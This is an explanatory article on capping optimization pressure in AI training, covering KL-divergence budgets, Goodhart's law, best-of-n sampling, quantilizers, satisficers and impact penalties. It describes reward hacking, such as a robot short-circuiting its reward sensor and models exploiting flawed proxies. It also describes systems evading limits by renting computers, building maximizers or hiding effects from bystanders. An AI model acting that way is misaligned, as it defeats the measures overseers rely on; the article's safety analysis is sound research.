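# Optimization pressure as a capped safety budget in AI training

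## What a budget for optimization pressure would measure

A divergence budget is a proposed limit on how far training may move an AI model from an earlier version that its developers trust. The developer would measure the distance after each round of training, add up the distances, and stop when the total reached a stated maximum. An outside auditor would check the total. The budget is meant to address a familiar problem in machine learning, which is that training pushes a model toward high scores on an imperfect measure of what people want, and a hard enough push can produce a model that scores well but behaves badly. Researchers use the phrase "optimization pressure" for how strongly a training or selection process favours whatever scores well on the chosen measure. They don't all use it for the same quantity, which makes it harder to cap.

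### Models and the stages of training

For each prompt, a language model gives a probability distribution over outputs, meaning that every possible output has a probability. The model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Machine-learning researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook on training chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from each state of the environment to probabilities over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer.

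Developers shape this distribution in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. *Lecture 1*, an overview from the course that goes with Lambert's book, attributes the model's knowledge and fluency to this stage. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, then trains it on examples of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones.

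The scores often come from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer and express that prediction as a number. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can do the scoring instead.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, went through these stages once, with about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds, and some developers train nine or more specialist models and merge them into one. A budget therefore has to measure optimization pressure without a single "before" and "after" to compare.

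The distance is measured from an earlier, trusted model called the reference model. This is usually the instruction-tuned model or a checkpoint (a saved copy) from earlier reinforcement learning, and Lambert's reason for the choice is that the developer likes its style and wants to stay near it. A safety budget requires more of the reference model than a style the developer likes. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) distinguish a policy that people actually trust from a base model that only predicts what such a policy would do, and they show that staying close to the base model may fail to control an advanced system.

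### Why the score is only a proxy

Training raises the proxy reward, the number that stands in for what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives two kinds of reason why the proxy and the goal differ. The first applies even to a perfectly stated objective, because the network can represent only some functions, the training data are finite, and the optimizer stops short of the best solution. The second is that nobody can state the objective perfectly, because human preferences are vague and depend on context. Both apply to a reward model, since it is itself a trained network.

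The second reason matters most. An optimizer that stops short optimizes the proxy less hard, which may be a good thing, and Maier and colleagues themselves later recommend stopping early as a safeguard.

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), trace that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), give the example of a student whose exam marks correlate with knowledge of the subject until the incentive to get marks is strong enough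 to make cheating worthwhile.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors in the score, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone (the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019)) will get players less able than their height suggested.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers are better up to a point and the reward model goes on favouring length beyond it.
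- Causal: someone intervenes on a thing that merely accompanies the goal, such as padding an answer because informative answers tend to be long.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure, and in AI training that agent could be the model.

The two examples about answer length come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who applied the four categories to reward models. They also worked out what the regressional kind can do by itself. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

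$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and noise have equal variances, half of every gain in the score is a gain in true quality and half is luck, so more pressure never lowers true quality. Researchers use "overoptimization" to mean that true quality falls under further training. When this happens, either the noise has a less favorable distribution or another mechanism is at work. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their trends might break down once models were capable enough for it.

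Maier and colleagues draw on results by El-Mhamdi and co-workers about the tails of two distributions, which describe how often the goal and the proxy's error take very large values. If the error has a thinner tail than the goal, strong selection stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, selection becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that training needs a principled limit, because nobody can write the goal down and so nobody can check which case applies or find the breaking point beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for having some limit, but it doesn't help decide where to set it. Their further claim that the harmful case is a plausible default is weaker, because the proofs cover particular families of distributions and the rest is a judgement about how many ways a proxy for human preferences can go wrong. True reward dropped under pressure in 19.3 percent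 of the experiments that Karwowski and colleagues ran in small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, so declines there were common but far from universal.

### KL divergence

The usual number for how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π for the trained model, π_ref for the reference model and y for an output to some prompt. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

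To estimate the divergence, one samples outputs from the trained model, divides each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Measuring the divergence across several prompts requires averaging over them too, so the result depends on which prompts are chosen.

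A prompt might have only two possible answers, yes and no. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and training raises yes to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats.

Swapping the two models and averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Because the divergence is asymmetric, it is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners call it one because it is easier to say. It also violates the triangle inequality, so the divergences of successive steps can add up to less than the divergence between the start and end points.

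Averaging over the trained model's outputs gives heavy weight to new behaviour that the reference almost never showed, and little weight to behaviour that has disappeared. If training in the example had removed "no" altogether, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while averaging over the reference's outputs instead would make it infinite. If "no" stands for a refusal, a model could therefore stop refusing while the measured divergence stayed small.

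### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a good way to build intuition for nats. The method draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The selected outputs follow a new distribution, so the method defines a new policy, whose divergence from the reference model can be measured in nats.

To find it, rank all outputs by score and express each rank as a number u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw from the reference model is equally likely to land anywhere. The chance that all n draws land below u is uⁿ. The best draw therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for the reference. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n. Hence

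$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The opposite direction behaves very differently. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound for it as n − 1 − log n.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Opposite direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 |

The largest n here is the one Gao and colleagues used to test their predictions. Ten nats corresponds to choosing the best of sixty thousand answers. Beyond small n, each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds only about 2.3 nats, so a slightly higher cap can permit much more selection.

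*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long answers, but can be far too high when repeats are likely. If the reference model is a fair coin and heads is the preferred outcome, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) for any n, but the formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100. For a budget, an overestimate is better than an underestimate because the developer would count more divergence than actually occurred, not less.

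### Four meanings of optimization pressure

The phrase may name training compute, the number of updates to the model, the gain in proxy reward, or the distance from the reference model. (There are more. Karwowski and colleagues define pressure through the strength of the term that holds training back, and Maier and colleagues through how small a top fraction of candidate models survives selection.)

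A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal or company duties apply, as under the European Union's AI Act. People compare a divergence budget to a compute threshold because both need a single number that a developer can count and a regulator can write into a rule. But compute is a guide to how capable a model is likely to be. Most of it may go into pretraining, which builds the reference model, and a small amount of further compute used to optimize a badly flawed reward may do more damage than a large amount used to optimize a good one.

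Counting updates fails because updates differ in size, and the size of a change to a network's internal parameters is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* notes in its survey of training methods that small parameter changes can have arbitrarily large effects on the policy. An update count would also miss best-of-n sampling, which makes no updates but can still reach ten nats.

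The gain in proxy reward is a more serious alternative to KL divergence. Training optimizes it directly, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike when they plotted true quality against proxy reward than against KL divergence. Its weakness as a regulatory unit is its arbitrary scale. Gao and colleagues had to recentre their reward models' scores before comparing them, and a laboratory that replaced its reward model halfway through training would then be measuring on a different scale.

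One reason to budget distance from the reference model is that its unit, the nat, means the same thing whatever the reward was. An auditor with both models and a set of prompts can also estimate this distance from the probabilities each model gives to sampled text. In addition, the theory of limited optimization gives guarantees in terms of how far a policy departs from a trusted one.

Gao and colleagues already describe KL distance as "a resource to be spent", and Lambert writes of a "KL budget", both for a training run. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) comes closer to governance. It models the constraints that a vendor builds into a system as a "deviation budget", which limits how far, in KL divergence, a customer's prompts and workflows can shift the system from its baseline. A running total across training runs, checked by an outsider, would go beyond all of these. It would also go against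 some current practice. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, trained them without any penalty for KL divergence from a reference.

KL divergence is a difficult unit for a budget because training methods use it at very different rates. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve a model and to make it worse, and they advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add almost none. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that a considerable part of a KL budget can go to changes that contribute little to performance. A cap in nats therefore means little without a stated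 training method, reference model and set of prompts.

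## Quantilizers and the guarantee that a cap on selection can give

A cap in nats does give a guarantee about harm when a quantilizer selects the outputs. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed this method in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI system whose operators want it to make money on the stock market. The operators don't want it to cause a crash, but their utility function leaves this out, so the system doesn't take it into account. A quantilizer would use the same incomplete function but select less strongly, by an amount the operators fix beforehand.

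### How a quantilizer chooses

The operators supply a base distribution γ, a utility function U and a fraction q. The base distribution gives every available action a probability, and the operators have to trust it. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. In a divergence budget, the reference model would be the base distribution and the proxy reward would be the utility function.

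The system ranks the actions by expected utility. It works down from the best, adding up their base probabilities until the sum reaches q, and then samples one action from this top group in proportion to those probabilities. If the last action would push the sum past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 1 the system imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer.

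Suppose human traders hold an index fund 60 percent of the time, research companies and buy their shares 39.9 percent of the time, and illegally spread false rumours to move a price 0.1 percent of the time. Rumours have the highest expected profit and the index fund the lowest. A maximizer always spreads rumours. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of this human behaviour, ranked by expected profit. That tenth consists of all the rumour-spreading (0.1 percentage points) and part of the share-buying (9.9 points), so the quantilizer spreads rumours 1 percent of the time and buys shares 99 percent of the time. It has a higher expected profit than the human traders but is ten times as likely to break the law.

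### The bound on expected cost

Let c(a) be any harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, on the sole condition that c is never negative. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution. Inside the top group the quantilizer multiplies base probabilities by at most 1/q, and outside it sets them to zero, so Q(a) never exceeds γ(a)/q. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

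This derivation doesn't use the utility function U, so the bound holds however wrong U is, even if an enemy wrote U to rank the most harmful actions first.

Every action in the top group is 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is log(1/q). (An action on the cut-off makes it slightly smaller, but the difference is negligible when each possible output has a tiny probability, as with long answers.) For q = 0.01, this is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the base causes some disaster once in a million choices, setting c to 1 for the disaster and 0 otherwise gives a bound of one in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches that rate only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent. If disasters are unrelated to the ranking, their rate stays at one in a million.

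The bound also addresses an old objection to satisficing, or accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base to do this, and MIRI expects that a sensible base would rarely do it.

If the operators can estimate the base's expected cost, C, in the same units as utility, they can also calculate how much selection to allow. After subtracting cost, the quantilizer's expected value is at least its expected utility minus C/q. Suppose utility is an action's rank, from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value, 1 − q/2 − C/q, is highest at q = √(2C). For a one-in-a-million disaster that costs a hundred times the range of utility, C is 0.0001, the best q is about 0.014, and the cap is 4.3 nats. If the disaster is a hundred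 times worse, the best q is about 0.14 and the cap falls to 2.0 nats. Few proposals for a divergence budget come this close to giving a specific number, though its accuracy depends on the estimate of C.

The condition that costs are never negative limits the guarantee. Ordinary actions may have large downstream effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out on average. Counting the bad effects separately makes the base's expected cost very high. A quantilizer could also keep most of the bad effects while losing the good ones that offset them. Taylor recognized that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

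### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that no rule gives more utility than a quantilizer if the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and wants the 1/q bound to hold for every such cost.

The proof first shows that any rule satisfying the bound for all cost functions must give each action at most 1/q times its base probability. Suppose a rule exceeds this limit for some action. Choose a cost function that is zero everywhere except at that action, and scale it so that the base's expected cost is 1. The rule's expected cost is then more than 1/q, which breaks the bound. Among rules that respect the limit, the q-quantilizer gets the most expected utility because it gives the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

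Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) states the result in terms of the worst-case ratio, the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely than under the base distribution. Quantilizing gets the most utility for a given limit on that ratio, and varying the limit gives the best available trade-offs between utility and guaranteed protection. A cap on average KL divergence does not limit the ratio, so a trained model could stay within 4.6 nats and still lack the quantilizer's guarantee.

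"Most utility" here means utility as measured by the flawed function U, and the quantilizer is optimal only if developers know nothing about the cost. They usually know something, and if they can recognize certain outputs as dangerous, deleting those from the base before quantilizing will beat quantilizing alone.

### Many choices in a row

The 1/q bound applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes 100 choices independently at q = 0.5, each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of 100 choices can be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. The divergences from the base distribution add up to about 69 nats.

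Taylor describes a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base chooses each option half the time. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. No single trade is ever more than twice as likely as under the base, but the full sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI, which the base would almost never produce by chance.

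Quantilizing the sequence as a whole avoids this. Suppose that in each of two rounds the system picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform and q = 1/8. If the system quantilizes each round separately, both numbers land above 0.875, which has a base probability of 1/64. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, which have a base probability of 1/8. If all the harm lies where both numbers exceed 0.875, the separate method multiplies the expected harm by 64 and the joint method by only 8.

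A cap on each choice would be enough if total harm were the sum of the harms from individual choices, because total expected harm would then be at most 1/q times the base distribution's total. The bound doesn't cover harms that arise only from a combination of choices, and nobody can rule those out by examining each choice separately.

The cap therefore has to apply to a whole plan or episode, which makes it very tight. A factor of 100 spread evenly over 100 choices leaves q = 0.955 for each, so the system may discard only the worst 4.5 percent of its options at every step. For a language model each token is a choice, and the same factor, 4.6 nats, spread over a 500-token answer is less than 0.01 nats per token. It is also unclear where an episode ends, and a cap on each conversation does not cover a plan that runs across several.

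Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for sequential decisions that sits between these two extremes. In her setting a system moves through a finite set of states, and each state carries a known reward R and an unknown, non-negative penalty. All that anyone knows about the penalty is a limit on what a trusted reference policy σ would incur on average. Kosoy looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result against the worst penalty that fits this description, and called it "quantilal". She proved that it maximizes

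$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s (with later times counting for less) and η is the weight of the penalty. The ceiling thus moves from the probability of each action to the time spent in each state. A system could act quite differently from the reference at every step and lose little, as long as it visited the same states about as often.

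Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But her method needs a known model of how actions lead to states, and it assumes that each state has its own harm. The trading example fits this assumption only if the state includes the whole record of trades, which means there are 2 to the power of a million states.

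### A safe and useful base

All these bounds multiply the base's rate of harm, so using them requires knowing that rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model causes disaster in fewer than one in a million outputs requires about three million consecutive harmless outputs and a judge who can recognize a disaster.

*Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick from a large heap is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked the apples, while a hard search for the "best" apple may pick a bad one. The essay leaves open where a trusted base would come from. A uniform distribution over everything a system could do is easy to specify, but there is no reason to trust it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization from a uniform base among the decision rules it analyses for a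 tendency to seek power. Human behaviour is a better candidate, although Cohen and colleagues stressed that a model that predicts trusted humans is not itself a trusted human.

To be useful, the guarantee also needs a base that succeeds at the task far more often than it causes disasters. If a useful action has base probability p, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q, so q must be about as small as p for the quantilizer to succeed reliably. A disaster with base probability d then has probability at most about d/p.

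A humanoid robot given random motor commands would almost never make coffee, so a quantilizer that used those commands as its base distribution would need a tiny q. If the base is instead people steering the robot with a joystick, and they manage to make coffee half the time, q = 0.25 is small enough. A base that solves a research problem once in a billion attempts needs a q of one billionth. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under that base, the bound on its probability is then 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

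### Quantilizing when the reward is corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tried the idea on agents that see a wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. An agent that maximizes observed reward will stay in the shower.

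Their quantilizing agent first explores every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Let k of the N states be corrupt, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. In the worst case all the corrupt states clear the threshold and are truly worth nothing, while the others are worth only δ. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least (1 − δ)N states clear the threshold. The average true reward is then at least

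$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives at least (1 − √(k/N))². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the truth. An agent that maximizes reward could lose nearly everything under the same assumptions.

Randomness can help here because the corrupt states are the ones a maximizer seeks out. Whether it helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many different actions lead to the same corrupt state, so an agent that randomizes over actions ends up there almost every time. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because they may all collect their reward from one corrupt state.

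They tested the agents in a small grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs, was:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, a standard method | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

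The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid, but with only one goal tile, that setting did little better than Q-learning. Good tiles were as rare as corrupt ones, which violated the assumption that good states are plentiful. Results also varied a lot between runs.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound without these assumptions, but it can be much weaker. They call the general agent unsuitable for practical use because of the data, memory and computation it would need.

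### The debate over generative models

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a language model adds little, even though the model looks like a ready-made base because it learns from text that people wrote. The method it considers is to prompt the model for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, draw 1/q samples and return the best. With q near 1, the result is what a random good person would do, which is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. With a small q, the samples start to include characters the model rarely plays, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

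A commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it leaves out the hard tasks Jermyn had in mind.

Jermyn also objected that drawing 1/q samples yields only log(1/q) of selection, so developers might do better to use the compute for a larger model. The commenter suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs, which would shift most of the compute to training. However, the student would only approximate the quantilizer, so its probabilities would not be guaranteed to stay under the 1/q ceiling.

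The same commenter thought this statistical trade-off mattered less than the chance that the training distribution is itself unsafe. Jermyn had raised a version of this problem, that a prompt for a good person may produce someone who merely thinks of himself as good. Carey (2021) made the related point in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a prompted model is already a quantilizer. If a human would write a given prompt with probability q, conditioning on that prompt makes some continuations up to 1/q times as likely as they were before. For most prompts q is tiny, so guarantees that start from human text in general are very weak. A developer can instead measure divergence from the reference model given the same prompt, as a divergence budget would, but must then trust the reference model's answers to each prompt.

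According to another comment, the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost, the proxy utility minus the actual utility, has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the theorem needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution. But if a few very rare actions have extremely high costs, no feasible sample will be large enough to estimate that average, so the objection still applies in practice.

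One participant proposed avoiding the trade-off by asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist and repeatedly training the model on its own outputs, so that its standard for pretty good work gradually rises. Jermyn still worried that a smooth path may lead from the median human to a very dangerous model. The bound doesn't address this worry, because each round of training changes the base distribution and the factors from successive rounds multiply.

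### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of bound as a quantilizer, and developers use it routinely, whereas LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Among n draws from the reference model, a given output y appears n·π_ref(y) times on average. Best-of-n sampling can return y only if y appears at least once, so it returns y with probability at most n·π_ref(y). The worst-case ratio is therefore at most n, and the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most n times its value under the reference model. The exact output probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derived imply the same ceiling.

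Best-of-n gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its cut-off is soft. The best of 100 draws lands in the top 1 percent only 63 percent of the time. To imitate a quantilizer more closely, a developer can draw 1,000 outputs and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores, which still makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

| | Best of 100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Quantilizer, q = 0.027 |
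|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Chance of outscoring a reference output | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.7% |

For the same worst-case ratio, the quantilizer wins more often than best-of-n, as the optimality result requires. For the same KL divergence, best-of-n wins more often, but it can make a single output 100 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make one at most 37 times as likely. A laboratory would therefore favour best-of-n by capping divergence and the quantilizer by capping the worst-case ratio.

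A cap on selection limits the harm that selection can add but does not ensure that selection improves the answers. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the failures of best-of-n to reward models that are accurate only on typical outputs.

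The cost bound shows how fast such errors can grow. Let the cost be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, counting underrating as zero. If the cost averages 0.001 over the reference model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, then it averages at most 0.1 over answers selected as the best of 100. At n = 1,000, the bound allows an average of 1. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 increases the chance that the selected answer outscores a reference output only from 99.0 to 99.9 percent. *From Curiosity to Caution* keeps n the same and corrects the score by subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

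## Other ways to limit how hard a system optimizes

Quantilizing was one answer to a broader problem that MIRI set out a year later under the name "mild optimization". In the institute's research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to build a system that achieves its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, and doesn't try any harder than that. A modest goal is not enough, because a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use every resource it could get to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. Each extra check makes success slightly more certain, so a system that maximizes the probability of success never has a reason to stop.

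Taylor and colleagues couldn't say how to penalize excessive optimization because they didn't know how to measure it. Chess programmers can limit how many moves ahead a program searches so that human players have a chance. Unlike a chess program, a system that acts in the world might get around such a limit by renting more computers or writing a stronger program. Taylor and colleagues thought that developers might be able to tune such a system's capabilities to a safe level if they could first stop it from modifying itself or outsourcing its computation.

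### Satisficing

A satisficer, an idea from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, takes the first action it finds whose expected result clears a threshold. The threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. Suppose the goal is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent probability. The first plan the system considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would pass. So would a plan to build a maximizer. Nick Bostrom, who suggested satisficing for advanced AI, acknowledged this flaw.

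A satisficer's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it draws plans at random from a trusted distribution until one meets its threshold, it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of that distribution that meets the threshold. The designer chooses the threshold but may not know the resulting q or the bound on harm that follows from it.

### Aspiration-based agents

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024), the user gives the agent a target range, called an aspiration, that sets both a lower and an upper limit on the expected total of some metric. The agent uses a model of its environment to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action.

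Suppose a robot should pick an average of 18 to 22 apples a day. If it goes to the near orchard, its expected total is between 0 and 16, depending on how it works there. If it goes to the far orchard, its expected total is between 24 and 32. Neither range contains the target. The robot provisionally chooses the near orchard and shifts the target down to 12–16 so that it fits. For the far orchard, it shifts the target up to 24–28. Going to each orchard with probability one half brings the average back to 18–22.

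At the far orchard, sun and rain are equally likely. The robot can expect 28 to 40 apples in sun and 20 to 24 in rain, which average out to a range of 24 to 32. The middle of its current target, 26, is a quarter of the way up that range. The robot therefore aims a quarter of the way up the range for the actual weather, which is about 31 apples in sun and 21 in rain, so the average is still 26. It adjusts the target this way at every step.

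If the target is achievable and the model is correct, the expected total is guaranteed to fall within the target range. The guarantee applies only to the average, so picking no apples on half the days and 40 on the other half would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover any harm that the metric leaves out.

For such harms, Dima and colleagues rely on the agent being free to pick any action as its provisional choice. The agent could favour actions that keep the variance low, that avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, or that have a low KL divergence from a default policy learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these scores outright, since that would bring back the extreme optimization they want to avoid. They suggest choosing at random, with better odds for safer-looking actions. This is sensible, but unlike the quantilizer,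 it doesn't bound unknown harm.

### Impact penalties and allowances

An impact measure tries to limit how much a system changes, whatever its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the utility function

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where u is the value of the goal, R is the impact and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u so that the system can't accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge gain. This turns the penalty into an allowance. Let u run from 0 to 1, and let doing nothing have no impact. Doing nothing then gives U of at least 0, so a system that maximizes U never picks a plan with μR greater than 1. Its impact is at most 1/μ.

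The difficulty is defining R. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a summary of the world predicted under the system's plan with a summary of the world predicted if the system did nothing. Taylor and colleagues objected that this counts intended effects too. A system that builds a house for someone could lower its impact score by keeping the owner out, because living in the house would change the owner's life.

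Alexander Turner and co-workers proposed a different measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve each of them. The hope is that a system which preserves these abilities also preserves its ability to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has managed to write down. With Q_i(s,a) for the best total reward the system could still collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and a₀ for doing nothing, the penalty is

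$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Suppose doing nothing leaves the attainable values of two goals at 10 and 6, and some action changes them to 4 and 9. The penalty adds the sizes of the two changes, 6 + 3 = 9, so a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss. One version divides this by the sum of the values under doing nothing, 10 + 6 = 16, to get 0.56. The system then subtracts the result, times a weight λ, from its ordinary reward.

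The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward, but it doesn't cap the penalized quantity unless the reward has an upper limit, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method has no principled way to set λ and doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the system does harm. Their variant adjusts λ after every action. For a target harm rate of 5 percent, λ rises by 0.95 of a fixed step after a harmful action and falls by 0.05 of a step after a harmless one, so it settles only when about one action in twenty is harmful. The long-run harm rate stays at or below the target if a high enough λ makes the system fall back on a safe default. However, someone has to recognize each harm after it happens, and limiting the long-run average doesn't prevent a single catastrophe.

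None of these penalties limits a system's effort. It could work extremely hard to keep its impact score low, for example by using every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it, as Taylor and colleagues warned.

### Stopping training early

Developers often end training early so that a model doesn't fit the quirks of its training data. Taylor and colleagues call this an ad hoc form of mild optimization, and Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. A penalty on KL divergence can have a similar effect to stopping early.

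A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy reward first moves the policy's point straight in the proxy's direction. When the point reaches a face, it slides along that face, and its path turns further from the proxy's direction with each new face.

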